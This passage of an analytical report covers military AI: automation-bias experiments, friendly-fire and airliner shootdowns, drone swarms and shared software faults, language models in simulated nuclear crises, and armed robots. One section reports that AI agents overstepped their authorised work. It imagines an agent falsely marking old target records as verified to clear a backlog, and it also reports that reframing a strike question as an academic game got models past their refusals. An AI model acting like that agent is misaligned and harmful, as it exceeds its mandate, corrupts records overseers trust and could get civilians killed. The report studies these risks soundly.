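*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much greater reliance on bad advice. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight aerial photographs, each for 0.65 seconds, with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile. They did this twelve times. The robot warned them that it could be wrong but not that its answers were random.

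In the first experiment, 135 students reversed their identifications in 58.3 per cent of the cases in which the robot disagreed. Their initial answers were 72.1 per cent accurate, but their final answers in those cases were only 53.8 per cent accurate. In the second experiment, 423 adults online reversed their identifications in 67.3 per cent of disagreements, and accuracy fell from 65.0 per cent at first to 41.3 per cent after the robot disagreed. Participants also reversed their decisions about whether to kill in roughly two-thirds of disagreements. It made little difference whether the robot looked and talked like a person or answered in a text box.

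The two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable, because Holbrook and colleagues counted only disagreements. Still, one likely reason for the large gap is that people in the easy aircraft rounds could check the advice against the picture, while those in the drone task had only a fading memory of what they had seen. A reviewer who sees a blurred image and a confident label is closer to the people in the drone task.

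In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imagined war. After advice to minimise total deaths, 30 cadets (48 per cent) changed their answer, with almost no difference between the two kinds of adviser. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed their answer again. The dilemma has no correct answer, so this shows influence rather than error, and the study had no comparison group that answered twice without advice. But an officer whose view of civilian deaths changes with the latest advice is a weak check on that advice.

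*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection, found that software pointing out possible targets did not improve alert participants' performance. Tired participants became more confident in their false alarms. A tired reviewer on a night shift in a long air campaign may likewise be worse at spotting mistakes and less aware of it.

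None of these experiments gives an error rate for soldiers. A student in a simulation knows that nobody will die, has no lawyer or colleague to consult, and has usually had only a few minutes of practice. Soldiers have more training, but also more fear and fatigue, and commanders who want results. Soldiers may also have seen the software work correctly a thousand times. Their error rate could be lower or higher. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures. The West Point study is closer, but it was a 12-minute survey for a tiny amount of course credit. Experiments with volunteers can show that wrong advice changes many people's minds when the evidence is uncertain, even if they believe the stakes are serious.

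### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that uses radar and a computer to identify incoming aircraft and missiles and guide interceptors towards them. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that Patriot's manufacturer described it as automated with human override. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) reports that Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis system can, under some conditions, fire without a person triggering each shot.

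On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery tracked a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait. The battery's computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the British accident report, the classification rules were very broad because they had to cover many types of such missile from around the world. The battery sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but the Tornado didn't answer, probably because its equipment had failed.

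The crew had about one minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had. Their training had focused on recognising general types of threat and included little on spotting false alarms. They believed a missile was coming for them, so they fired in self-defence and killed both men in the Tornado.

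Ten days later, Patriot computers showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) recounts that a commander ordered the launchers made ready but did not order them to fire. But the launchers were in automatic mode and fired as soon as they were ready. The interceptors hit a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killed its pilot.

Breaking Defense reports that two of the war's 11 Patriot launches brought down allied aircraft. It also quotes John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, as writing that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fits this description well, because the person who made the decision got nearly all their information from the computer that had made the mistake.

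Trust in the computer was only part of the problem. The same crew might have held fire if the Tornado had had a working transponder or the battery had had proper communications. The Hornet case is different because the people in charge had not yet decided to shoot.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's armed forces also used. The ship's Aegis system, which combines radar tracking with weapon control, soon detected the airliner.

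The airliner's transponder was sending a civilian code, but a sailor on the Vincennes reported a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had probably left his equipment aimed at the airport and picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Another sailor looked for the flight in a timetable and missed it. The ship sent repeated radio warnings, but the airliner's pilots did not reply and may not have realised the warnings were for them.

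Crew members then called out that the aircraft was descending and speeding up towards the ship, but the data Aegis recorded showed it climbing. Captain Will Rogers had less than four minutes between hearing of the possible threat and deciding to fire. Two missiles destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The captain of a nearby American frigate, the USS Sides, had judged the same aircraft to be no threat.

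The Navy's investigators found that the equipment had worked. They blamed stress and what they called "scenario fulfillment", meaning that the crew expected an attack and unconsciously distorted the data to fit. Aegis recorded the right altitude and the civilian code, but it didn't identify the plane as an airliner, and the crew labeled it an "F-14" themselves. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, who cite the case as algorithm aversion, therefore go too far when they write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner.

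The equipment also made it hard to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. The large screens did not show this, so sailors had to compare successive altitude readings on a small display. A later analysis suggested that a change in track numbers may also have misled the crew. Aegis had given the airliner a new number and reassigned its old one to an American jet that was descending far away, so anyone who looked up the old number would have seen the jet's data instead of the airliner's.

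Telling soldiers to trust machines less would prevent some disasters and cause others. A Patriot crew that doubted its computer might not have shot down the Tornado, but the Vincennes crew needed to take its computer's data more seriously. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how the Army ran Patriot and the Navy ran Aegis. It concludes that training, doctrine and procedures can all build automation bias into an organisation, and that efforts to reduce the bias can work but won't prevent every accident.

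### The case that autonomy can save civilians

Supporters of autonomous weapons can point to the Vincennes as an example of fear distorting judgement. Software doesn't panic, get tired or want revenge for a friend's death. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that robots could therefore follow the law of war more reliably than soldiers. A soldier who is unsure whether a man is reaching for a weapon may shoot first to stay alive. An army can let an uncrewed machine wait, move closer or hold fire until it is shot at, because only equipment would be lost. A weapon with good sensors could also detect a child and abort in the last second, faster than any pilot could.

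The United States made a version of this case in a paper at the UN conference on conventional weapons in Geneva in November 2026. According to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, citing Newsweek, it argued that autonomous functions can help armies apply the law of war and can reduce the risk to civilians compared with weapons that lack them. It also argued that blocking responsible innovation would defeat the convention's humanitarian purpose.

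The best evidence that people do this work badly comes from the Pentagon. The New York Times obtained 1,311 of the military's confidential assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018. The military had judged 216 of the reports credible (Khan, 2021). In July 2016 American forces bombed what they took for three Islamic State staging areas near Tokhar, Syria, and reported 85 fighters dead. They had hit houses where families were sheltering and killed more than 120 villagers. In Ramadi, Iraq, they struck a building after seeing a man drag in a child, whom they mistook for an "unknown heavy object."

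The files repeatedly cite confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes. Analysts mistook rescuers running towards a bombed building for fighters, and men riding motorcycles together for an attack about to begin. Some strikes went ahead after only seconds of video. In other cases civilians were visible in the footage, but analysts missed them or nobody passed the information on.

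In more than half of the credible cases, the weapon killed one or two civilians who had entered the target area after it was fired, when human approval could no longer protect them. This finding supports the case for autonomy particularly well, because software that recognised people and steered the weapon away might have saved some of them, if there was an empty place for it to land.

### What the casualty files can't show

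Many of the other deaths came from errors that software would share. At Tokhar the villagers were inside houses, where neither an analyst nor software could see them through a drone's camera. When families sleep through the day during Ramadan, the street looks empty to both. Software doesn't panic, but it would still attack a house that an intelligence officer had wrongly labelled as a headquarters.

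A last-second abort does not require software to choose targets. Engineers could build a missile that turns away from people but still have a person choose its target. This would offer much of the promised benefit with less of the risk, since the software could cancel an attack but not start one. The American paper's claim, as reported, is about autonomous functions in general, and good results from guidance or abort functions would not show that software selects targets well.

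Even if the weapon has no fear or anger, the people who set it up can. A vengeful commander can choose a low confidence threshold or a crowded search area. Software also lacks the reluctance to kill that sometimes holds soldiers back, unless somebody designs it in. Participants in both of Holbrook's experiments were less willing to abandon a judgement of "civilian" than a judgement of "enemy". That reluctance is a safeguard, though it will sometimes spare a real enemy.

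Lawrence Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser whose study of civilian deaths was largely suppressed by the military, described a more general problem to Khan. He said the military used precise weapons to make attacks it might otherwise have avoided, such as strikes in city streets, rather than to lower the risk to civilians. If autonomy halved the civilian deaths per strike but led an army to carry out three times as many, total civilian deaths would rise by half.

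### A comparison that would settle it

Defenders and critics of autonomy often choose comparisons that favor their side, such as an ideal machine against a frightened soldier or a crude machine against a careful soldier. A fair test would give people and machines the same scenes, and only the testers would know the truth about each person and object. The scenes would include ordinary streets as well as battlefields, and people who are surrendering, wounded or carrying tools. The test would compare people deciding alone, people advised by software, software deciding alone, and software that can only veto a human decision.

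The human teams should have their normal sources and be able to ask questions or wait. If testers limited them to the drone's camera picture, the test would only compare how well people and software read that picture. The software should be the version the army uses. For each arrangement, testers would count both the civilians wrongly attacked and the real targets missed, because counting only the civilians would favor a weapon that never fires.

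Such a test would need about 2,300 decisions from each arrangement to have an 80 per cent chance of telling an error rate of 2 per cent from one of 1 per cent. Even a test that large can't reproduce the fear of real combat, which supporters say makes people's decisions worse. Armies would also need investigators on the ground to count civilian deaths in actual operations, so that they could compare the arrangements both per strike and in total.

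Machines may turn out to make fewer mistakes than people, but nobody has yet measured either error rate well enough to say. Even the figures for human error are unreliable. In the files Khan examined, military officials had interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two cases. The Pentagon often dismissed reports because video showed no bodies, although much of the footage was too short to tell. The paper's reporters found hundreds of deaths missing from the official count. The files also cover reported harm and leave out most strikes, so dividing 216 by 1,311 doesn't give an error rate.

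### From approval to monitoring

The Pentagon has begun planning for less human involvement before this evidence exists. In April 2026 it approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, the official guidance on how American forces choose what to attack. It did not publish the document, but Bloomberg reviewed it and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop" systems, in which a person initiates actions. It envisions a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems.

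The same document warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. It says that automation can't replace human thinking and that commanders remain responsible whatever tools they use. It also calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official added that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The statement and the doctrine can both be accurate, because the statement describes the present and the doctrine describes a possible future. The phrase "critical operational decisions" is also ambiguous, since it could cover every attack or only the decision to start a campaign.

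Directive 3000.09 requires only appropriate human judgement, not a person in the loop. That makes it hard to defend a defence official's statement, quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities.

Moving from approval to monitoring reverses what happens when a person does nothing. If an officer is distracted, confused or cut off by jamming, a strike that needs the officer's approval doesn't happen, but one that the officer is only monitoring goes ahead. Under monitoring, failing to act can therefore kill. The West Point experiment couldn't measure such failures because participants only reacted to advice, so its reassuring result doesn't extend to the monitoring that the new doctrine describes.

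## How one fault can spread across many weapons

Monitoring becomes harder as the number of drones per person grows. If each drone needs one decision every ten minutes, an operator with three drones has more than three minutes for each decision, but one with 200 has three seconds. In practice, the operator of a large group can only give orders to the whole group and leave the details to software that all the drones share. A single mistake in that software, or in the data it distributes, can affect every drone at once.

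### How a swarm divides its work

The simplest coordination only stops several weapons from attacking the same target. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* gives the example of Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile, which entered service more than 20 years ago. In a salvo, the first missile attacks the highest-priority target, the second the next, and so on. Russia's V2U drones do something similar by sight, using wing colours that mark each drone's place in the order of attack. If the second drone sees the first miss, it takes over the target.

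Newer systems coordinate by radio. With Nemyx, made by the American company Auterion, the operator selects a target and the software carries out the attack. The drones attack targets in order of priority, and if one drone is lost, another automatically takes its target. Software from Swarmer, a Ukrainian-American company, often runs a reconnaissance drone and two bombers. The operator tells them to search an area and attack an enemy position once they spot it. The reconnaissance drone maps a route for the bombers, and the software decides which one drops its bombs and when.

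In such a group, the drones may exchange conclusions rather than pictures. If a scout mistakes a farm lorry for an army lorry, the bombers may receive only a position and a label, with no sign that the identification was uncertain. If the first bomber then crashes, the replacement function repeats the mistake by sending another to the same lorry. This is an inference from how the systems work, and no public report describes a swarm that killed civilians this way. The nearest reported weakness is in the V2U, where a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may attack out of turn, and the drones behind it then follow it.

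Sharing can also reduce errors if the drones check one another. Suppose each of three drones has a 5 per cent chance of marking a particular civilian lorry as a target, and the group attacks only if at least two agree. If their errors are independent, the chance of an attack falls to about 0.7 per cent. But if all three run the same detector and see the lorry from the same side, they will probably make the same mistake, and the chance stays close to 5 per cent. If the group instead attacks whenever any one drone marks the lorry, and the errors are independent, the chance rises to about 14 per cent.

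### What swarms have done so far

Ukraine's use of swarms is small in scale but fairly well documented. An officer told the Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by To Vima, that his unit had used Swarmer's software more than 100 times, usually with three drones. Other units had used up to eight, and the company had tested 25. A mission needed three people instead of nine. At one stage the drones overloaded their own network by exchanging too much information. Bob Tollast, a researcher at RUSI, said many people would not call these operations a full swarm, a term that could mean hundreds of drones moving and reacting together.

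In May 2026 the head of the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre said that swarms were still being tested, while Swarmer's US chief executive, Alex Fink, said his company had used early swarm technology in combat since April 2024, according to The Standard's *Sci-fi or battlefield reality?*. They may mean different things by "swarm". Fink also said that nobody could yet trust the technology to decide what was a valid target, and that his company wanted people to decide. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, called swarms "totally overhyped", though his company is developing other kinds of autonomy.

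Later reports mostly concern ways to save pilots' time. In *One pilot, five bombers*, Mukhina (2026) describes a Ukrainian unit in which one pilot runs a raid by five drones. In November, *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) described groups of drones that carry cargo to the front without satellite navigation. The software plans routes that avoid collisions, and the operator flies the drones by hand only in the final minutes. Russian commentators also reported Ukrainian attacks with 300 to 400 drones on 13 March 2026. The Straits Times suggests that swarms may have played a role, but the number alone doesn't show that the drones coordinated.

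The largest claims come from China. State television reported on 20 January that one soldier had controlled more than 200 drones in a test by the National University of Defence Technology, according to Asia Society (2026). The state-owned China Electronics Technology Group claims that one person can control 96. Its engineers said on state television that "even with zero signal", the drones would know how to complete the mission together, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China’s Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026). Such displays may show that one person can command many aircraft flying together, but they are not evidence that the drones would pick the right targets or keep working when an enemy attacks their network. The American military's research agency has set a higher goal of 250 drones per pilot, but Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* describes tests of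 its swarm tactics in a virtual environment.

### A thousand drones with the same fault

Suppose an army sends 1,000 drones on a mission, and each has a 1 per cent chance of attacking something it shouldn't. If the errors are independent, there will be an average of ten wrong attacks per mission, and only one or two missions in a thousand will have more than 20.

Now suppose the drones make no individual errors but share one hidden fault, which appears in 1 per cent of missions and makes every drone attack wrongly. The average is still ten wrong attacks per mission, but 99 per cent of missions have none and the other 1 per cent have 1,000 each.

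| Per mission of 1,000 drones | Independent errors | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong attacks | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of no wrong attacks | almost zero | 99% |
| Chance of more than 20 | about 0.15% | 1% |
| Number of wrong attacks in a bad mission | just over 20 | 1,000 |

An army that knows only the average can't tell these cases apart. Trials may not help much either. Independent errors would show up in the first full-scale trial, but the shared fault has about a 60 per cent chance of not appearing in 50 trials. The army would need about 300 trials to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. A clean record over a few dozen missions is therefore weak evidence against a rare shared fault.

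Real faults usually lie between these extremes. A detector that mistakes tractors for armoured vehicles in snow will fail only where there are both. But snow tends to fall on a whole district at once, so the drones there would fail at the same time. People can share errors too. A thousand pilots given the same wrong briefing may all attack the wrong village, although some might notice signs of civilian life, such as washing lines, and question the briefing.

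Using different software in different drones limits how many drones a single fault can affect. If four suppliers each provide 250 drones, and each supplier's software has an independent 1 per cent chance of a fault on each mission, some fault appears in about 4 per cent of missions but usually affects only 250 drones. The average is still ten affected drones per mission. This works only if the faults are independent, and suppliers who train their detectors on the same footage from the front may well share blind spots.

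When engineers find a fault in shared software, they can correct it in every drone at once, which is much faster than retraining a thousand pilots. Shared software is also cheaper to buy and maintain, so armies have good reasons to standardise.

Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the proposed US command would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. This could put the same fault into far more weapons, though one headquarters could also insist on better testing than many small programmes can afford. A memo of 30 November 2026 sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for sending the president a choice of commander, and 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's initial capability. Creating the command requires legislation, but according to the memo the defence secretary can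 delegate existing authorities if Congress doesn't act.

### Faults that arrive through the network

A software update can also spread a fault to drones after they leave the factory. Hindustan Times points out that the US Air Force can load new tactics onto the YFQ-44A this way, without changing the aircraft. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, even though the company withdrew it after 78 minutes. No public report describes an update that made armed drones attack the wrong targets, so the danger is an inference from ordinary computing.

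The documented failures of networked military drones mostly involve boats. In May 2025 the US Navy tried to launch about 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice, autonomy software from Anduril. The boats rejected their inputs and idled, and crews spent the night towing them to shore. Law in Action's blog post *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* repeats this account from press reports and adds that the Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. In another test that July, a drone boat stalled off California. While officials worked on a software glitch, a second boat ran into it and vaulted over its deck, according to The Japan Times (2025). These failures killed nobody, and stopping is usually safer for a boat than for a drone in the air.

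Corrupted data could do as much damage as faulty software. If a headquarters sends every drone the same map with a hospital marked as a depot, they all start with the same error, whether someone altered the map deliberately or mistyped an entry. The stale record in Minab shows that a false entry can lead to a deadly strike, but people planned that attack. There is no public case of corrupted shared data misdirecting a group of autonomous weapons.

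An enemy might also break into the link between operators and drones. In 2009 American forces found that militants in Iraq had intercepted unencrypted video from US drones, but had not taken control of the aircraft. Iran claimed in 2011 that it had taken over an American surveillance drone and landed it, while US officials blamed a malfunction. Nobody has shown that an enemy turned an armed swarm on its owners. Such an attack could do more damage than one on separately piloted drones, because one control connection may command the whole swarm.

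Lost contact is much better documented. In August 2025, a global outage of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, cut off two dozen US Navy boats during a test off California. *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX* (Jeans, 2026) reports that the boats drifted and operations stopped for almost an hour. The link had also had problems in tests that April, when there was no global outage. A Navy safety report, quoted in NDTV, found that reliance on Starlink "exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load". Adding vehicles to a shared link makes an overload more likely and increases the number that an outage cuts off.

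A drone that loses contact can land, return, wait or continue its mission. Continuing makes jamming less useful to the enemy, which is why the Chinese engineers advertised it. But a swarm that continues without a signal also can't receive an order to stop.

### Escalation at machine speed

Automated systems can also set one another off, even if they belong to enemies. Suppose two states guard a border with weapons set to return fire automatically. A sensor on one side misidentifies a flock of birds as incoming drones, and that side's defences launch interceptors. The other side's radar detects the launch, and its software fires at the launcher. Each system does what its designers intended, and each new shot gives the other side a real reason to respond. If each exchange takes 20 seconds, there could be 15 exchanges in the five minutes a duty officer might need to reach a commander.

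Scharre's *Army of None* calls this a "flash war", after the flash crashes that automated trading has caused in financial markets. On 6 May 2010 a fund's computer program began selling about $4.1 billion of stock-index futures at a rate tied to trading volume, regardless of price. Fast trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the fund's program sold even faster. At its lowest that day, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, but it recovered most of the loss within minutes. Regulators published this explanation nearly five months later, and some researchers still dispute how much the fund's program mattered.

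The analogy with automated trading works well in one respect, because in both cases programs that react to one another can produce a result that none of their designers planned, before anyone understands what is happening. Armies may even be in a worse position than traders. Trading programs interact every day, so their owners can learn how rivals behave, but opposing weapons might interact for the first time in a crisis.

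In other respects, weapons are less prone to such spirals. A trading program can sell the same contract many times a second, while a drone has to fly to its target and explodes only once. People also still launch most weapons. The comparison is therefore most convincing for defences, jamming and cyberattacks, where automated responses can take seconds. It is much less convincing for a whole military campaign.

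Markets are also better at recovering. A five-second automatic pause at the futures exchange helped stop the 2010 crash, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Two enemies have no shared authority that could pause their weapons, and the damage from an explosion can't be reversed. A flash war is probably less likely than a flash crash but would be much harder to undo. No flash war between autonomous weapons has been documented.

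Uncrewed weapons can also make restraint easier. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike because, he said, killing people would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. This is a good argument for risking machines rather than pilots, but not for automatic retaliation, since the strike was stopped only because a person had time to reconsider.

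### Language models in simulated crises

AI could also contribute to escalation more slowly, by advising commanders. Researchers have studied this by having language models play national leaders. In the best-known recent study, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises. The models led two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

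At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. In 76 per cent of games, the crisis reached threats of strategic nuclear attack or worse. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Threats often failed, as opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A model that seems restrained in one test may therefore be much less restrained in another. Payne warns that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario, because only some scenarios had a deadline.

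The results include three cases of all-out nuclear war, but only one was a deliberate choice, made by Gemini. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action and the simulation's accident rule raised it to the maximum. The rule gave nuclear-level actions a 5 to 15 per cent chance of going further than the model intended, and the opponent couldn't tell that the escalation was accidental.

The 95 per cent figure counts whole games, which lasted about 16 turns on average. If the chance of nuclear use were only 10 per cent per turn, and independent each time, about 81 per cent of 16-turn games would still include it. The rules also rewarded escalation by giving territory to the side that chose the more extreme action. One of the invented leaders was described as an unpredictable risk-taker, and some scenarios stated that the model's opportunity might not come again. No human group played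 the same game, so the study can't show that people would have done better. The study also covered only 21 games, and newer models have since replaced all three that played.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study with simpler questions, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts, and put each prompt to every model five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the 76 escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers. Most of these were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in only 1.9 per cent of answers, but it also chose no escalation more often than any other model.

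The two studies are compatible because one counts single answers and the other counts games with many chances to escalate. The benchmark's more worrying result is that the models were inconsistent. When each escalation prompt was run five times with only the order of the options changed, all five answers matched for just 43 per cent of the prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The test had no correct answers, so Jensen and colleagues can't say whether any of these choices were mistakes. But an officer who asks once wouldn't know that the next run might recommend something else.

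The language of a prompt can change what a model recommends. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same decision in an invented conflict and varied only the language. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models also refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a strike, but all nine took part when the researchers presented the choice as a move in an academic game. Refusals in ordinary conversation are therefore a poor guide to what a model would do inside military planning software that describes the problem differently.

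An earlier study by Lamparth and others compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive. But experts in a game face no real danger either. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which simulated targeting decisions, notes that a wargame's level of abstraction can affect how much moral judgement goes into it. These experiments show that models' advice is unstable and sometimes escalatory, but they can't establish how likely nuclear war would be if a government used such a model.

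### AI agents in military command

The Pentagon wants language models to do more command work, but it is not proposing to let them command its forces. In June 2026 it announced what its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, called "an interoperable network of AI agents" for targeting and other command tasks. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that uses other software to carry out a task in several steps. One agent might search the target database, a second compare the result with satellite images, and a third draft options for an officer. Stanley said human judgement would remain at the centre of every targeting decision.

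Networked AI could prevent some mistakes. Targeting experts cited by NDTV hope that automated checks against public sources such as Google Maps will flag oddities for people to review. In its new targeting doctrine, the Pentagon likewise expects AI to verify data by comparing it across several platforms.

Agreement among platforms is weak evidence if they all rely on one source, as with data fusion in Maven. Agents built on the same language model may also share its weaknesses, just as a thousand drones with the same detector share its flaws.

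In 2026 AI laboratories also reported that some of their own agents had gone beyond the work they were authorised to do. For similar behaviour to kill someone in a military network, the agent would need permission to change something that affects an attack, such as a target's label, a drone's search area or the note that a person has verified a site. The people or software receiving the change would have to accept it without checking independent evidence, and the strike would have to go ahead before anyone noticed.

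The agent could cause harm without controlling a weapon or having any hostile aim. If a headquarters told it to clear a backlog of unverified targets, it might mark old records as verified because that was the quickest way to finish. An officer who trusted the mark could then approve a strike on a building that nobody had looked at for years.

The danger therefore depends heavily on which records the agents can change, and it is not publicly clear whether the Pentagon's agents can change them or only read them. A read-only agent may still mislead an officer with a bad summary, but the original record stays intact for someone else to check. If agents can also change records and send orders to autonomous weapons, an error in a record could lead to an attack without anyone noticing the error.

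## Armed robots in policing, guarding and crowd control

Police forces are also linking cameras, databases and drones, but very few of their machines carry weapons. Most armed ground robots belong to armies, which use them to guard borders or fight at close range. In almost every documented case where such a machine hurt someone, a person was operating it remotely.

| Machine | Example | Who decides to fire | Known use on people |
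|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentry gun | SGR-A1, South Korea | Disputed | None reported |
| Fixed sentry gun | Remote machine guns on the Gaza border | A soldier in a control room | Yes |
| Armed ground vehicle | Ukrainian machine-gun robots | A remote operator | Yes |
| Four-legged robot with a rifle | Chinese army robot dog | A remote operator | None reported |
| Police ground robot | Dallas, 2016 | Police, by remote control | Yes, one man killed |
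| Police drone with tear gas | Haryana, India, 2024 | Police, by remote control | Yes |
| Humanoid | Phantom MK1 | Unclear | None reported |

### Sentry guns

South Korea began funding the SGR-A1 sentry gun in 2003 to replace some of the soldiers who guard the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. Its cameras detect and follow a person by day or night. The software treats anyone inside the zone as an enemy and prompts them for a spoken access code. If the person doesn't give one, the gun can sound an alarm, fire rubber bullets or use live ammunition. An operator can talk to the person through the gun and override it.

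Sources disagree on whether the SGR-A1 can fire without an operator. According to a 2008 study from California Polytechnic State University, either a soldier or the robot itself could fire the gun. Alexander Velez-Green, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, also described the SGR-A1 as able to identify and destroy targets autonomously. He argued that such guns could make war less likely on this border by deterring an attack. But in 2010 the manufacturer, Samsung Techwin, said the robots could watch automatically but not fire automatically.

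The project is secret, so outsiders can't check whether the gun has an automatic mode. If it does, the ICRC's current wording covers the gun even if soldiers never switch that mode on.

Even on such a heavily guarded border, not everyone who enters the zone is an enemy. In October 2012 a North Korean soldier crossed the border and knocked on the door of a South Korean barracks to defect. He would not have known an access code, so a gun that fired on everyone without one would have shot him.

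Israel began installing remote-controlled machine guns along the Gaza border in 2007. Soldiers in control rooms watch video and fire the guns remotely, and the Israeli press has reported that they have killed people this way. Israel has also used remote guns for crowd control. In 2022, witnesses told the Associated Press that turrets above a refugee camp in the West Bank fired tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets at young people throwing stones. Software helped the guns track people, but soldiers chose whom to shoot.

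### Vehicles, robot dogs and humanoids

Ukraine uses ground robots mainly to carry supplies and wounded soldiers, but some carry machine guns or explosives. Operators steer the robots by video. One Ukrainian unit said a machine-gun robot had held a position for 45 days and was serviced about every two days. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and explosive-carrying ground robots. After one robot blew up at their dugout and another approached, the soldiers held up a sign saying they wanted to surrender, and the operators held back the second robot.

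According to Common Dreams, China is developing packs of robot dogs that carry rifles and has shown some of its newer robotic weapons in military exercises. At an exercise in Cambodia in May 2024, Chinese soldiers showed journalists remote-controlled robot dogs with rifles on their backs. The soldiers made the robots walk but did not fire the rifles. Such robots can climb stairs and enter buildings that would stop a wheeled vehicle.

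In 2022 six manufacturers, including Boston Dynamics and China's Unitree, pledged not to arm their robots, according to *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026), a review of new legislation by the law firm Mintz. Such a pledge does not stop a buyer from bolting a rifle onto a robot later.

Humanoids are the least developed of these machines. In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that an American company, Foundation Future Industries, was in talks to supply the Israeli military with up to 1,000 Phantom MK1 robots for use in Hamas's tunnels in Gaza. Eric Trump, a son of the US president, owns shares in the company and is its chief strategic adviser. Nearly everything known about the talks comes from the company's president, Mike LeBlanc, who says he met senior Israeli officers in September and toured tunnels with a robot. Israel National News' *Trump's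 son, the IDF and 1,000 robots for Hamas tunnels* notes that nobody has reported a signed contract and that Israel's defence ministry declined to comment.

The robots would look for tripwires and disarm booby traps, and might later fight. IBTimes UK's *Israel Could Send Humanoid Robots Into Gaza's Tunnels* reports LeBlanc's argument that they could spare soldiers dangerous jobs such as breaching doors. That is a good reason to send a robot first, but not necessarily to arm it.

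Khaberni's Arabic report *1000 روبوت بشري لأنفاق غزة* ("1,000 Humanoid Robots for Gaza's Tunnels") says the company has tested the Phantom robot with pistols and rifles. It reports that LeBlanc calls the robots fully autonomous, but doesn't say whether software would decide when to shoot.

The robot may not be ready for either job. When a BBC reporter visited in June, the MK1 on show had no internal battery, was not sealed against water or dust, and could not get up after a fall. The company says its next model will fix these problems. It sent two MK1s to Ukraine in February to try out scouting and supply work, and the trials included some tests linked to firing weapons, according to Israel National News' Hebrew edition. No report describes a Phantom being used in combat.

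### Dallas and San Francisco

On 7 July 2016 Micah Johnson, a former US Army reservist, shot dead five police officers in Dallas and then hid in a college building. He negotiated with police for hours and claimed to have planted bombs. Police fixed about half a kilogram of explosive to the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him by remote control and set off the charge, which killed him. This was the first known case of American police using a robot to kill someone. A grand jury later declined to charge the officers.

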